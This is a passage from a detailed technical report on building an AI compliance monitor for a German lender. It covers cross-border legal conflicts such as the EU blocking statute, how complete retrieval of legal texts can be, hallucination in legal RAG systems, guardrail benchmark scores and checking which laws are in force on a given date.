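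Small models had particular trouble with German law. Qwen3-8B answered 94.8% of the single-country questions correctly for China, 89.6% for California and 57.1% for Germany. Citations were weak everywhere. The best F1 score, which here compares the laws a model cited with the ones it should have cited, was 67.9 out of 100 for single-country questions and 51.5 for matching. When Yang and colleagues gave models passages from the correct country's law, some answers improved, but the combined score for answer and citation improved little.

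The safest approach for a monitor is to handle one country at a time. It can run one check using only passages from German law and another using only passages from Californian law, then compare the two verdicts. It should also label each passage with its country when it retrieves it, so that no model has to work out later where a rule came from.

CrossLex always names the countries, so it doesn't test whether a model can choose the right country. Other legal tests have the same gap. *DLawBench* (2026) has a model interview a client and write a memo, but its prompt specifies the legal system to apply. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Real-World Android Software Compliance Violations?*, Zhang, Ran and Tang (2025) tie every item to one named statute from Brazil, Singapore or Canada.

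### Rules that differ and rules that conflict

When two countries' rules apply, the monitor has to work out how to combine them. Let A₁ be the set of actions that the first country's rules permit, and A₂ the set that the second country's rules permit. The lender complies with both countries' rules if it picks an action in both sets, A₁ ∩ A₂.

Often the rules differ but can all be satisfied at once. If one country requires a bank to keep a record for at least five years and another for at least seven, keeping it for seven satisfies both. Applying the strictest rule works well in such cases, and it can make a missing fact unnecessary. The lender could require consent for advertising emails everywhere without asking where anybody lives, though this would block some lawful emails to Californians.

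*SCITUS* (2026), a framework for Canadian organisations that use AI, calls this policy "prudent compliance" and recommends meeting every requirement that might apply instead of working out the legal minimum. Its main argument is that Canada's federal and provincial AI requirements mostly add to each other, so meeting all of them costs less than paying lawyers to find out which are binding. That finding is specific to Canada, and the framework also identifies four kinds of conflict that an organisation's management has to resolve.

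Other apparent conflicts arise only because somebody missed an exception. The lender may keep identification records that it's legally required to hold even if the customer asks for erasure, because Article 17 of the GDPR excludes data that a company must process under EU or member-state law. A monitor that applied the strictest reading of both laws would report a conflict every time a customer asked for erasure. But a monitor also has to check that the exception covers the case, because models in the SafePyramid test often waived rules based on exceptions that didn't apply.

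In a real conflict, no action complies with both countries' rules, even after the monitor has accounted for every exception. If one country requires a bank to keep a record for at least five years and another requires deletion within three, no retention period is lawful in both. Neither rule is stricter than the other, and a monitor that always chooses the longer period, or always the shorter, will break one country's rule.

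### The EU blocking statute

American sanctions on Iran produced a real conflict of this kind. In 2018 the United States left the Iran nuclear deal and again threatened non-American companies with penalties for trading with listed Iranian businesses. The EU responded by adding the American statute behind these penalties to the annex of its blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96. Article 5 of that regulation forbids EU companies to comply with the laws in the annex, "actively or by deliberate omission", unless the European Commission authorises them to.

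Telekom Deutschland provided phone and internet lines to the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, a state-owned bank on the American sanctions list. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. On 16 November 2018, eleven days after the sanctions took effect, Telekom cancelled all its contracts with the bank. A Hamburg court ordered it to keep the lines running through the notice periods, and in December Telekom gave ordinary notice without giving a reason. The bank sued, arguing that Telekom's only reason was to comply with American law.

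In *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland GmbH* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 5 applies even if no American authority has given the company an order. A higher court in Cologne had held the opposite. Telekom also cited a Commission guidance note to argue that it remained free to end its contracts, but the court replied that the note was not binding. A company may still end a contract with a listed business without giving reasons. But if the evidence suggests that it did so to comply with the sanctions, the company has to prove otherwise.

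A monitor that always applied the strictest rule would fail here. American law looks stricter because it prohibits the business relationship, so the monitor would have Telekom cut the bank off, which Article 5 forbids. The legality of the cancellation also depends on the motive, which a monitor can't observe from the action alone. The monitor could even create evidence of the forbidden motive, if its log shows that it blocked a service to the bank because of a rule drawn from the American statute.

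There are ways to resolve such a conflict, but they require a person. According to the court's summary, *Judgment in Case C-124/20 Bank Melli Iran* (2021), a national court may annul the cancellation only if annulling it wouldn't cause the company disproportionate loss, and it matters whether the company applied to the Commission for an exemption. The Commission granted the securities firm Clearstream an exemption to comply with the American sanctions, and an EU court upheld it, according to the court's announcement, *The General Court confirms the Commission's decisions authorising Clearstream Banking AG* (2023). In these cases the monitor should stop applying rules by itself, set out both duties and pass the matter to the deployer's lawyers.

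Covington's *Reimposition of UN-Mandated Sanctions Against Iran and Additional EU and UK Sanctions* (2025) reports that the EU froze Bank Melli's assets again on 29 September 2025. EU law now restricts dealings with the bank too. *Iran Regime*, a notice from Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, says the restored measures don't apply retroactively to contracts made before 30 September 2025, subject to conditions.

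A similar conflict may soon arise over the International Criminal Court. The United States put the court on its sanctions list on 9 October 2026 but delayed the effect, according to The Brussels Times' *US sanctions spark new clash with EU over global justice system* (2026). Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urges the Commission to activate the blocking statute. On 4 December an EU commissioner gave no clear answer when reporters asked about it, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. If the Commission activates the statute, it could become illegal for a European company that supplies the court to follow a rule its monitor had adopted as a precaution.

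*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that companies keep a register of conflicts between jurisdictions. Each entry would record the conflicting requirements, the countries involved, the nature of the conflict, how the company currently handles it and what risk remains. A monitor could then apply a decision the lawyers have already made instead of asking them again for every customer.

### Layers within one country

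Several layers of law usually apply in the same place. In the Bank Melli case, the EU regulation contained the prohibition, but German law set the consequences. The German Civil Code makes a cancellation void if it breaks a statutory prohibition, and the company also risks a fine of up to €500,000. A monitor would have needed both the EU and German texts to find the prohibition and its consequences.

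The order in which a system searches these layers can cause it to miss one. *Navigating Global AI Regulation* (2026) describes a retrieval system that looks for one of 68 jurisdiction names in the user's question and keeps only passages from that jurisdiction. If the question names an EU member state and the search finds nothing for that country, the system adds EU rules. If it finds any German passage for a question about Germany, it might therefore never retrieve the GDPR. For compliance work, the monitor should search both layers every time, because an EU regulation overrides conflicting national law, while a directive normally takes effect through the national laws that implement it.

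In the United States, federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption. Where it doesn't, a company has to obey both. If a monitor's rules leave out a federal statute, the monitor may therefore overlook a duty or enforce a state duty that the statute cancels. *Who Governs the Machine?* lists the status of state AI laws as uncertain until the courts rule, because an executive order signalled that the federal government wants to override them. Local rules can also decide matters such as planning and traffic, which is why *Place Matters* (2025) named cities instead of countries when it put the same legal questions to models for Los Angeles, London and Sydney.

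### The lender's German and Californian customers

Suppose two customers, one living in Munich and one in Los Angeles, ask the lender's agent to delete all their records. The monitor fills in the connecting facts from the lender's files.

| Connecting fact | Customer in Munich | Customer in Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Lender's offices | Germany (known) | Germany (known); a US office (missing) |
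| Customer's home | Germany, from the identity check (known) | California, from the identity check two years ago (inferred) |
| Place of the effect | Germany, where the lender holds the records (known) | Germany for the records, California for the customer (inferred) |
| Lender's licences | German banking licence (known) | German licence (known); any US licence (missing) |
| Law named in the contract | German law (known) | The contract isn't in the file (missing) |

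The available information is enough to decide the case of the customer in Munich. EU and German law apply, and the exception in Article 17 resolves the apparent conflict between them.

The second customer's case starts the same way. The lender processes the data in Germany, so the GDPR applies even though the customer lives in California. The German duty to keep identification records also applies. The monitor can block deletion of those records without filling any of the gaps. The language the customer wrote in, English or German, makes no difference.

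California's privacy act also gives residents a right to deletion, but only against businesses above a certain size, and it exempts data covered by a federal financial privacy law. These limits matter less for the lender because the customer has a right to erasure under the GDPR anyway. The deadline is 45 days in California and normally one month in the EU, so the lender can satisfy both laws' deadlines by following the stricter one.

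The customer's loan application is a harder case. US federal rules on equal credit opportunity require lenders to keep consumer applications for 25 months after the decision. If those rules apply to the German lender, it must keep a document that the customer wants erased. The GDPR's exception for legal duties wouldn't cover this, because it applies only to duties under EU or member-state law. The lender might have another ground for keeping the application. German commercial law might also require the lender to keep it, which would remove the conflict.

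Whether the American rules apply depends largely on whether the lender lends in the United States, which is one of the missing facts. The monitor should hold the application and ask the lender whether it has a US office or licence and where it made the loan. If the lender does lend in the United States, the monitor should ask a lawyer what to do with the application and include the federal rule and Article 17.

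## Finding the relevant texts and judging what was missed

EU and German law govern the Munich customer's request, and the monitor has to find the relevant provisions. A missing provision is harder to notice than a wrong one, because nothing in the search results shows that it is missing. If the lender's monitor retrieved the right to erasure in Article 17(1) of the GDPR but not the exception for legal obligations in Article 17(3), it would let the agent delete records that the lender must keep.

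### Where a monitor can search

| Source | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open web | Has something on almost any question | Anybody can publish there, and many pages are second-hand |
| Official legal database | Has the full text of the rules | Usually covers one legislature or regulator |
| Curated collection | Somebody has vetted every text | Leaves gaps, and its texts age |
| Packaged rule set | Somebody has already turned the law into checkable rules | The monitor depends on the publisher's selection and reading |

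The laws in the lender's case are available in free official databases. The EU publishes its legislation on EUR-Lex, Germany's justice ministry runs a site with nearly all federal statutes, and California's legislature publishes the state's codes. BaFin publishes its circulars on its own site, so a monitor that searches only these databases would miss them.

A keyword search in such a database works only if the query contains the words the legislature used. The German Money Laundering Act calls the duty to keep records an *Aufbewahrungspflicht*, which a search for "record retention" won't match. Following references can also fail. The exception in Article 17 covers duties under "Union or Member State law" without listing any, so a monitor could follow every link in the article and never reach the German statute. It has to search for retention duties separately.

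With a packaged rule set, the monitor would not need to do this search. *Constitutional AI Protocol -- Regulation Record Specification* (Sato, 2026) proposes that compliance specialists turn legal provisions into structured records, which certified publishers would sign and put in a registry. A developer would import the package for the GDPR like a software library. A compiler would translate the records into Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services, and a program would check each step against the resulting policies before the agent takes it. The document is a single-author Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). It expires on 28 December 2026 and is not a standard.

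Under this proposal, rules could still be missed in two ways. The publisher might not turn a relevant provision of a law into a record, or the developer might not know to import the package that contains it. Sato's example imports packages for the GDPR, an article of the EU's AI Act, a Japanese privacy law and American rules on reporting suspicious transactions. A German lender that copied this list would get the GDPR but not the German Money Laundering Act. The lender might not notice the omission, because the developer isn't expected to review the compiled policies except when debugging.

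### Standards that cost money

Some rules are hard to obtain even after the monitor has identified them. Standards bodies claim copyright in standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and sell them. Laws sometimes refer to such standards, which raises the question of whether a text can be part of the law and still be for sale.

Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that publishes legal texts online, has brought this question before courts in the US and the EU. In the EU, it and the Irish group Right to Know asked the European Commission for four harmonised standards, mainly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. European bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a product that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held that the four standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest required their disclosure.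 The case was about access to documents held by the Commission, and the court didn't decide whether harmonised standards can be under copyright.

In the United States, three standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards. A federal appeals court in Washington held in September 2023 that noncommercial posting of standards incorporated by reference into law is fair use. In another case involving Public.Resource.Org, the Supreme Court had ruled in 2020 that Georgia could not claim copyright in the annotations to its official code, because the legislature counted as their author.

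These rulings help a monitor only in part, because they don't cover standards that no law refers to, and a company that sells a monitor may not count as noncommercial. A monitor that can't read a standard should list it as unread and ask the deployer for a licensed copy. If it filled the gap from blog posts or a model's memory, nobody could check the resulting rules against the original.

### A curated collection compared with the open web

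*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of Evrópuvefur, a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the EU. The test took place before the service's relaunch ahead of a referendum scheduled for August 2026. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from its own web searches. Five reviewers, all social science students with a background in European affairs, scored 449 of the answers and flagged unsuitable sources.

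| Result | Curated articles | Open web |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Accurate, among answers that addressed the question | 89% | 85% |
| Publishable with minor edits, among the same answers | 87% | 72% |
| At least one cited source flagged | 6% | 35% |

The figures in the last row aren't directly comparable, because reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The 35% for web answers (65 of 187) is still informative, and most of those flags were for untrustworthiness. The most common complaints were that a page came from a partisan outlet, that it was an opinion piece, or that the answer cited a second-hand report when the original was available. Usually only one reviewer judged each source, so another might have disagreed.

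The curated collection had a low answer rate partly because its articles dated from 2011 to 2013. When the articles didn't cover a question, the model's response usually indicated this. That is useful to a monitor, which can then search elsewhere or ask the deployer. A monitor that searches the open web gets no such signal, because the search almost always returns something.

Web answers with a flagged source did about as well as the others on readability, scope and answering the question. A lender's employee who reads a well-written provisional rule therefore can't tell from the wording whether it is based on a statute or a blog.

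Telling the model to prefer a list of trusted domains raised their share of citations only from 12% to 21%. A monitor's developer would do better to restrict the search tool to approved sites. This is easier for law than for politics, because each statute has an official publisher.

### An agent that collects policies

The closest thing to an automatic search for a field's rules is the collecting agent behind Poly-Guard, a test of guardrails. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, describe how it gathers safety policies:

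1. The agent looks for web pages that contain policies in a given field.
2. It picks a suitable tool for each document, such as a PDF or HTML parser.
3. It reads the table of contents and builds a tree of the sections.
4. It works through the tree, checks each section for policy content, and adds any linked or referenced section to its queue.
5. It combines what it has found into one structured document.

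A language model then extracts the rules in two passes. It first lists every prohibited action it finds in the text. It then splits compound rules, merges duplicates, groups the rules into categories and standardises the wording. This produced more than 1,000 rules from over 150 documents in eight fields, including finance, law, education and cybersecurity.

The finance rules depend heavily on the choice of documents and on the extraction prompt. All 706 come from five reports by bodies such as the Alan Turing Institute, the OECD and the US Treasury. Most of the reports are about AI in finance, and none is a statute. The prompt limited extraction to ways somebody could misuse a language model and excluded routine compliance, such as know-your-customer procedures. A duty to keep identification records would probably have been left out even if the documents had contained it. The filter makes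 sense for a test of harmful requests, but it would remove much of what the lender's monitor needs.

Kang and colleagues report how many documents and rules they collected, but do not estimate how many they missed. To do so, they would have needed to compare the agent's collection with an independent list of the policies in at least one field. The study therefore shows that an agent can gather many rules, but does not show that it can gather a complete set.

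The researchers used the rules to write requests and conversations, some of which broke a rule while others only resembled a violation. They rewrote the harmful finance requests to sound well-intentioned. They then tested 19 guardrails. These are some of the F1 scores, here on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Guardrail | Finance | GDPR | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 | 78.2 | 67.9 |
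| MDJudge 2 (OpenSafetyLab) | 76.9 | 81.7 | 64.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 64.6 | 64.4 | 47.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 58.5 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 1.9 | 7.2 | 11.7 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Text moderation service (OpenAI) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Five of the 19 guardrails scored below 2 on finance, which means they caught almost none of the harmful requests. A newer version was not always better, as the two Llama Guard models show. The guardrails ran in their default configurations and used their own categories, without receiving the 706 rules. The scores therefore show how poorly some built-in categories cover finance, but not how well a guardrail would apply rules it was given. The test also leaves out routine duties, so even Granite Guardian's 90.4 isn't evidence that it would protect the lender's records.

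### Errors in answers drawn from retrieved law

Even when the monitor searches the right law, it can miss a relevant passage or add a claim that no passage supports. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) measured unsupported claims in eight retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, in which a language model writes its answer from retrieved passages. The systems combined four language models with two search methods. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and E5 compares numerical representations of meaning.

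The systems answered 149 questions on the GDPR in English and 168 on Luxembourg's Civil Code in French. A program split each answer into claims and looked for support for each in the retrieved passages and a reference answer. The researchers then repeated the test with six of the systems on 142 questions that a legal expert had written. The table gives the percentage of answers with at least one unsupported claim.

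| System | GDPR | Civil Code | GDPR, expert's questions | Civil Code, expert's questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 with GPT-5 | 20.1 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| E5 with GPT-4 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| E5 with GPT-5 | 36.2 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |
| BM25 with Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| E5 with Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |

The rates range from 8.3% to 48.3% on the main questions and from 4.2% to 42.3% on the expert's. Das and colleagues conclude that the main trends also held on the expert's questions, and the small Llama model did badly in both tests. But BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rate on the Civil Code questions and one of the higher rates on the expert's, so a lender shouldn't choose a system from one set of questions. Most of the faulty answers contained only one unsupported claim, which is easy to overlook in a long answer. GPT-5 was the newest model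 in the test, and current models may do better.

For comparison, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) report in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* that an earlier study of commercial legal research tools found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. The tools' main fault in that study was citing real legal sources that didn't support their answers. The figures come from different questions and definitions, so they can't show whether the field has improved.

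The same benchmark paper measures how much the searches missed. On the GDPR, the ten passages that BM25 retrieved contained 82% to 86% of the points in the reference answers, and those from E5 contained 65% to 67%. The system already knew which law to search, so these figures don't account for the risk of missing a whole statute. The French figures are harder to interpret because BM25 scored about 65% with two of the language models and over 90% with the other two, even though the choice of model shouldn't affect what the search finds.

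How the system divides the law also matters. Das and colleagues cut both texts into pieces of 600 tokens, roughly 450 English words, with some overlap. A cut can fall inside Article 17, putting the right to erasure in one piece and the exception in the next.

The program that checked the claims also made mistakes. When the researchers compared its labels with a legal expert's, it had found only one of the seven GDPR claims that contradicted the source, and nearly all the contradictions it reported were false alarms. It was much better at recognising supported claims. The overall rates are therefore rough, and a monitor that used such a program to check its own rules could miss a rule that contradicts the statute.

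Questions with a false premise caused particular trouble. One asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, when the GDPR has no such requirement. Many systems answered as if it did. A monitor writes its own queries, so it can avoid false premises. "Which rules govern the deletion of a bank customer's records?" is a safer query than "Which rule requires the bank to delete the customer's records?", because the second assumes that such a rule exists.

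Court decisions seem harder to find than statutes. *CANLEGALRAGBENCH* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 search configurations on 532 questions about Canadian case law. The best configuration found 46% of the reference cases in its top ten results and 63% in its top 25. BM25 did much worse than methods based on meaning, the reverse of the GDPR result. This may be partly because the Canadian questions imitate people describing their problems, often in everyday language, whereas judges write in legal terms.

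Zhao and colleagues point out that these scores can understate a system's performance, because several cases may support the same answer and a lawyer needs only some of them. When experts reviewed the results for 30 questions, they found that some of the cases counted as wrong were relevant. Missed texts matter more for a provisional rulebook, because the monitor may need both a retention duty and a consent requirement, and one can't replace the other the way two cases on the same point sometimes can.

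### How complete a survey of statutes can be

The best measurements of completeness come from surveys of American state law. Every year, attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months listing the unemployment insurance rules of all fifty states. Hariri and Ho turned this survey into a benchmark called LaborBench. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 yes-or-no questions from LaborBench to test Stanford's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) and two commercial tools. One of the questions is whether a given state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business.

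STARA divides a state's code into provisions, records where each one sits in the code, and adds the definitions, cross-references and parent provisions needed to understand it. A language model then judges each provision against the question, instead of only the ten best passages. An optional keyword filter saves computing time by first excluding provisions that look irrelevant. Searching all fifty states for one question takes about 3.3 hours, or 50 minutes with four running in parallel.

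In the table, recall is the share of true "yes" answers that a system found, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that were right.

| System | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| STARA | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| STARA, after correcting the answer key | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Best earlier retrieval system | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Westlaw AI | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Lexis+ AI | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.64 |

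Westlaw AI had the highest recall, mostly because it answered "yes" so often. For example, it reported alternative ways of calculating eligibility in 49 states, while the attorneys had listed 38. Lexis+ AI missed most of the rules. Its answers also depended on how many states the user asked about at once. When the researchers repeated 24 questions with three states at a time instead of all fifty, half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. So if a monitor needs only German law, a broad survey may not give the same result as a narrow search.

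The answer key needed correcting because the attorneys had missed rules too. Of STARA's 181 apparent false alarms, 135 were real provisions missing from the official survey. Michigan alone had nine such omissions among 31 questions. A list made by human experts can therefore be incomplete, and a monitor whose results differ from it isn't always wrong.

Of the 69 provisions STARA itself missed, 24 belonged to two of the 40 types of question: whether part-time job seekers qualify, and whether a state covers more nonprofit organisations than federal law requires. States word these rules in many different ways, and the keyword filter sometimes removed the relevant provision before the model could read it. Other rules were not in the statutes. Utah, Oregon and Nevada deal with part-time work in regulations or policy documents, which STARA didn't search in this test.

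The corrected recall of 0.89 is probably still too high. The researchers added the rules that STARA had found and the attorneys had missed, but any rule that both missed is left out of the calculation.

### The arithmetic of omission

A high recall for single rules can still leave a rulebook incomplete. Suppose the lender's monitor needs 20 rules and finds each with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all 20 is

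0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

On average it finds 19 of the 20 rules, but it finds the full set only 36% of the time. To find the full set 95% of the time, it would need to find each rule with a probability of about 0.997. The next table shows the chance of a complete set for other values.

| Chance of finding each rule | 5 rules needed | 20 rules needed | 50 rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 61% |
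| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.89 | 56% | 10% | 0.3% |

The bottom row uses STARA's corrected recall. That figure comes from yes-or-no questions about one field of American law, so it can only illustrate what a good search tool might achieve for a German bank.

Independence is a strong assumption, and STARA's results count against it. Rules in the same statute tend to be found or missed together, as do rules with the same unusual wording. In each of the following cases, the monitor still finds any given rule with probability 0.95 and misses one rule on average.

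| How the misses occur | Chance of a complete set | Average number missing when the set is incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 36% | 1.6 |
| In four groups of five rules | 81% | 5.4 |
| All 20 together | 95% | 20 |
| Exactly one rule missing every time | 0% | 1 |

When misses cluster, the monitor has a complete set of relevant texts more often, but each failure is larger. It might miss the whole Money Laundering Act instead of one section. A gap that large can be easier to notice, because a compliance officer will question a bank's rulebook that has no money-laundering rules but may overlook one missing exception.

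Suppose the 20 items are ten rules with one exception each. The chance of finding a given rule but missing its exception is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%, and the chance of this happening for at least one of the ten rules is 39%. If each exception is in the same article as its rule, a monitor that always retrieves the whole article avoids this error. The chance of a complete set also rises from 36% to 60%, because the monitor needs only ten successful finds instead of 20.

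This would give the lender's monitor the exception in the third paragraph of Article 17, but not the German retention duty to which it applies. The exception alone shows that some records may be exempt, but not which ones. The monitor should search for the duty rather than conclude that the lender has none.

### Estimating what a search has missed

A monitor can't count the rules it hasn't found, but it can estimate their number by searching twice in different ways. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Let a be the number of relevant rules that only the first search found, b the number that only the second found, and c the number that both found. If the two searches are independent, the estimated number that both missed is

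ab / c

For example, in the survey of start-up programmes for unemployed people, STARA and the attorneys found the same nine states, the attorneys found one more, and STARA found five more. The estimated number of states that both missed is 1 × 5 / 9, or about 0.6.

For the lender, one search might use German keywords in the official database and the other search a curated banking collection by meaning. If both find the same 12 relevant rules, the keyword search finds four others, and the collection search finds three others, the monitor has 19 rules and the estimate is that both searches missed one more. An irrelevant rule that only one search returns inflates the estimate, so somebody has to remove such rules first. The estimate will be too low if both searches tend to miss the same awkwardly worded provisions, which is likely when they use the same language model or index.

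A search that finds nothing also needs interpretation. Suppose the monitor considers it equally likely that a retention duty exists and that none does, and its search would find an existing duty 89% of the time. If the search comes back empty, the chance that a duty exists anyway is

(0.5 × 0.11) / (0.5 × 0.11 + 0.5) ≈ 0.10

If a duty would make the deletion a violation, the chance of a violation is well above 0.02, the level below which the monitor should allow an action under the losses assumed earlier. The monitor should therefore ask the lender. With a recall of 0.29, like that of Lexis+ AI, the chance would be 0.42, and the empty result would be only weak evidence that no duty exists. The search would need a recall of about 0.98 before an empty result could justify allowing the deletion, and even that assumes a deletion is no worse than an ordinary violation.

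The monitor's question to the lender should list what it searched as well as what it found. For the customer in Munich, it could report that it read Article 17 in full and searched the German federal statutes for retention duties, but did not search BaFin's circulars and had no access to the standards the lender has agreed to follow. A compliance officer at a German bank would notice at once if the Money Laundering Act was missing from the results, and could add it before the agent deletes anything.

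## Checking that a text is in force on the date that matters

Suppose the compliance officer adds the German Money Laundering Act to the monitor's results. The monitor now has the right statute, but possibly an old version of it, and it may also have found a newer law that doesn't apply yet. Both mistakes are easy to overlook because an outdated section looks like a current one. The monitor needs the wording in force on the as-of date, which for the customer in Munich is the day the agent would delete his records.

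### The dates in a law's life

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | An official journal prints the final text | The EU published its new anti-money-laundering regulation on 19 June 2024 |
| Entry into force | The text becomes part of the law | The regulation entered into force on 9 July 2024 |
| Application | People and companies have to follow the text | Banks have to follow the regulation from 10 July 2027 |
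| Amendment | A later act changes some of the wording | A 2026 regulation changed several dates in the EU's AI Act |
| Repeal | A later act ends the law | A 2024 directive repeals the EU's older money-laundering directive |
| Transitional rule | A special rule covers cases that began before a change | Generative AI systems already on sale got four extra months to mark their output |

De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that a legal search system should store these dates separately, so that users can look up what the text was on a given day, whether it was in force, and whether it applied to events on that day. The European Legislation Identifier, the EU's standard for describing laws in databases, already has separate fields for entry into force and applicability.

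A law can also end without an express repeal. It may expire, a court may declare it invalid, or a newer law may contradict it without mentioning it (tacit repeal). De Martim recommends that a system either rely on an official decision that the old law has ended or pass the question to a person.

Laws can also be retroactive. If a law published in March applies from January, an action in February may become a violation that nobody could have recognised at the time. A monitor's log should therefore contain both the as-of date and the date the monitor consulted its source, so that an auditor can tell whether the monitor misread the law or read it correctly before it changed.

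### A regulation in force that doesn't apply yet

EUR-Lex puts the label "In force" on the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the new anti-money-laundering regulation. In December 2026 this label is correct, but banks don't have to follow the regulation yet. Springflod's *Article 90 Entry into force and application* reproduces the article that sets the dates. The regulation entered into force on the twentieth day after publication and applies from 10 July 2027, except in two cases, where it applies from 2029. A&O Shearman's *Package of EU Anti-Money Laundering Legislation Published* calculates the twentieth day as 9 July 2024 and identifies the two cases as football agents and certain transactions of professional football clubs.

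A search for EU law on keeping bank customers' records could easily put this regulation near the top, because it is recent, official and on the right subject. A monitor that accepted every text marked "In force" would adopt a rule that no bank has to follow yet. For now, the lender's duty comes from the German Money Laundering Act. Eucrim's *The EU's New AML Single Rulebook Regulation* explains that the EU has so far regulated this field through directives. The national laws that implement them diverged, so the EU chose a regulation instead.

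The monitor can't rely on German law staying the same until July 2027. The EU passed a new directive together with the regulation, and the directive's articles have different deadlines, in July of 2025, 2026, 2027 and 2029 (Regulation Tomorrow, 2024). These deadlines bind the member states, not the lender, whose duties change on the date set in the German amending act.

If the customer repeats his request in August 2027, the monitor should use the new regulation. It should also look for special rules on records that the lender collected earlier.

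### A deadline that moved nine days before it arrived

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were not due to apply until 2 August 2026. These systems include software that scores people's creditworthiness, so a lender's monitor might well have a rule about them. The EU then postponed the duties, and the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) gives late technical standards and late national supervision as reasons.

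White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the omnibus was signed on 8 July 2026, was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into products that EU safety law covers.

Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes the amendment's publication as coming at the very last minute. A monitor that had last checked the Act on 1 July would have started enforcing the postponed duties on 2 August. A monitor that relied on news could have applied the amendment too early. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reported the final approval on 9 July, when the amendment was agreed but wasn't yet law.

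A monitor also has to store dates for each provision, and sometimes for a single point within a paragraph, because parts of the same law can start to apply at different times. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended Article 113 of the EU AI Act, which gives 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. The first two chapters have applied since February 2025, except for a few new prohibitions in Article 5, which apply from 2 December 2026.

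Transitional rules can also depend on facts about the case. The AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable format. As Lewis Silkin explains, a system on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, while a system marketed later had to comply at once. So on 1 October, a chatbot could lawfully produce unmarked output if it had come onto the market in July, but not if it had done so in September. To apply the right deadline, a monitor needs the date the system came onto the market.

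### Versions from memory

A monitor's model may not reliably remember which version of a text was in force on a given date. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on Chinese statutes without letting them look anything up. The best score for recalling when a version took effect was 88%. When asked which version of a statute was in force on a given date, no model scored above 61%.

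On average, 85% of the wrong answers to the version question named the right statute with a wrong or missing version label. GPT-5.4 most often left the label out. LegalOne-8B, a smaller model trained on Chinese law, most often invented an amendment when the original text was still in force. When GPT-5.4 was allowed to reason at length, missing labels fell from 60% to 30% of these errors, but invented ones rose from 8% to 19%. A simple program can reject a rule with no version label, but to catch an invented label, it has to compare the label with the versions in an official database.

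In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) measured how outdated knowledge affects legal answers. They had a model write questions from old and new versions of six German statutes, including the Civil Code, the Commercial Code and the Income Tax Act. Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed 697 questions and accepted 312. Of these, 115 depend on an amendment made after the tested models' training data ended, and 197 require an older version of the law.

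In one of the questions on recent amendments, a tenant objects to the end of his lease by email on 20 February 2025. The Civil Code required a signed letter until 1 January 2025, when an email became enough. A model with older training data will probably output that the objection is invalid.

The researchers tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the 115 questions in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two kinds of search in a collection of dated statutes. The table gives the percentage of answers with a perfect score on each measure.

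| Model and measure | Memory | Web search | Dated statutes, search by meaning | Dated statutes, table of contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, outcome | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| GPT-5.1, version applied | 14 | 17 | 75 | 73 |
| GPT-5.1, reasoning | 0 | 3 | 50 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, outcome | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
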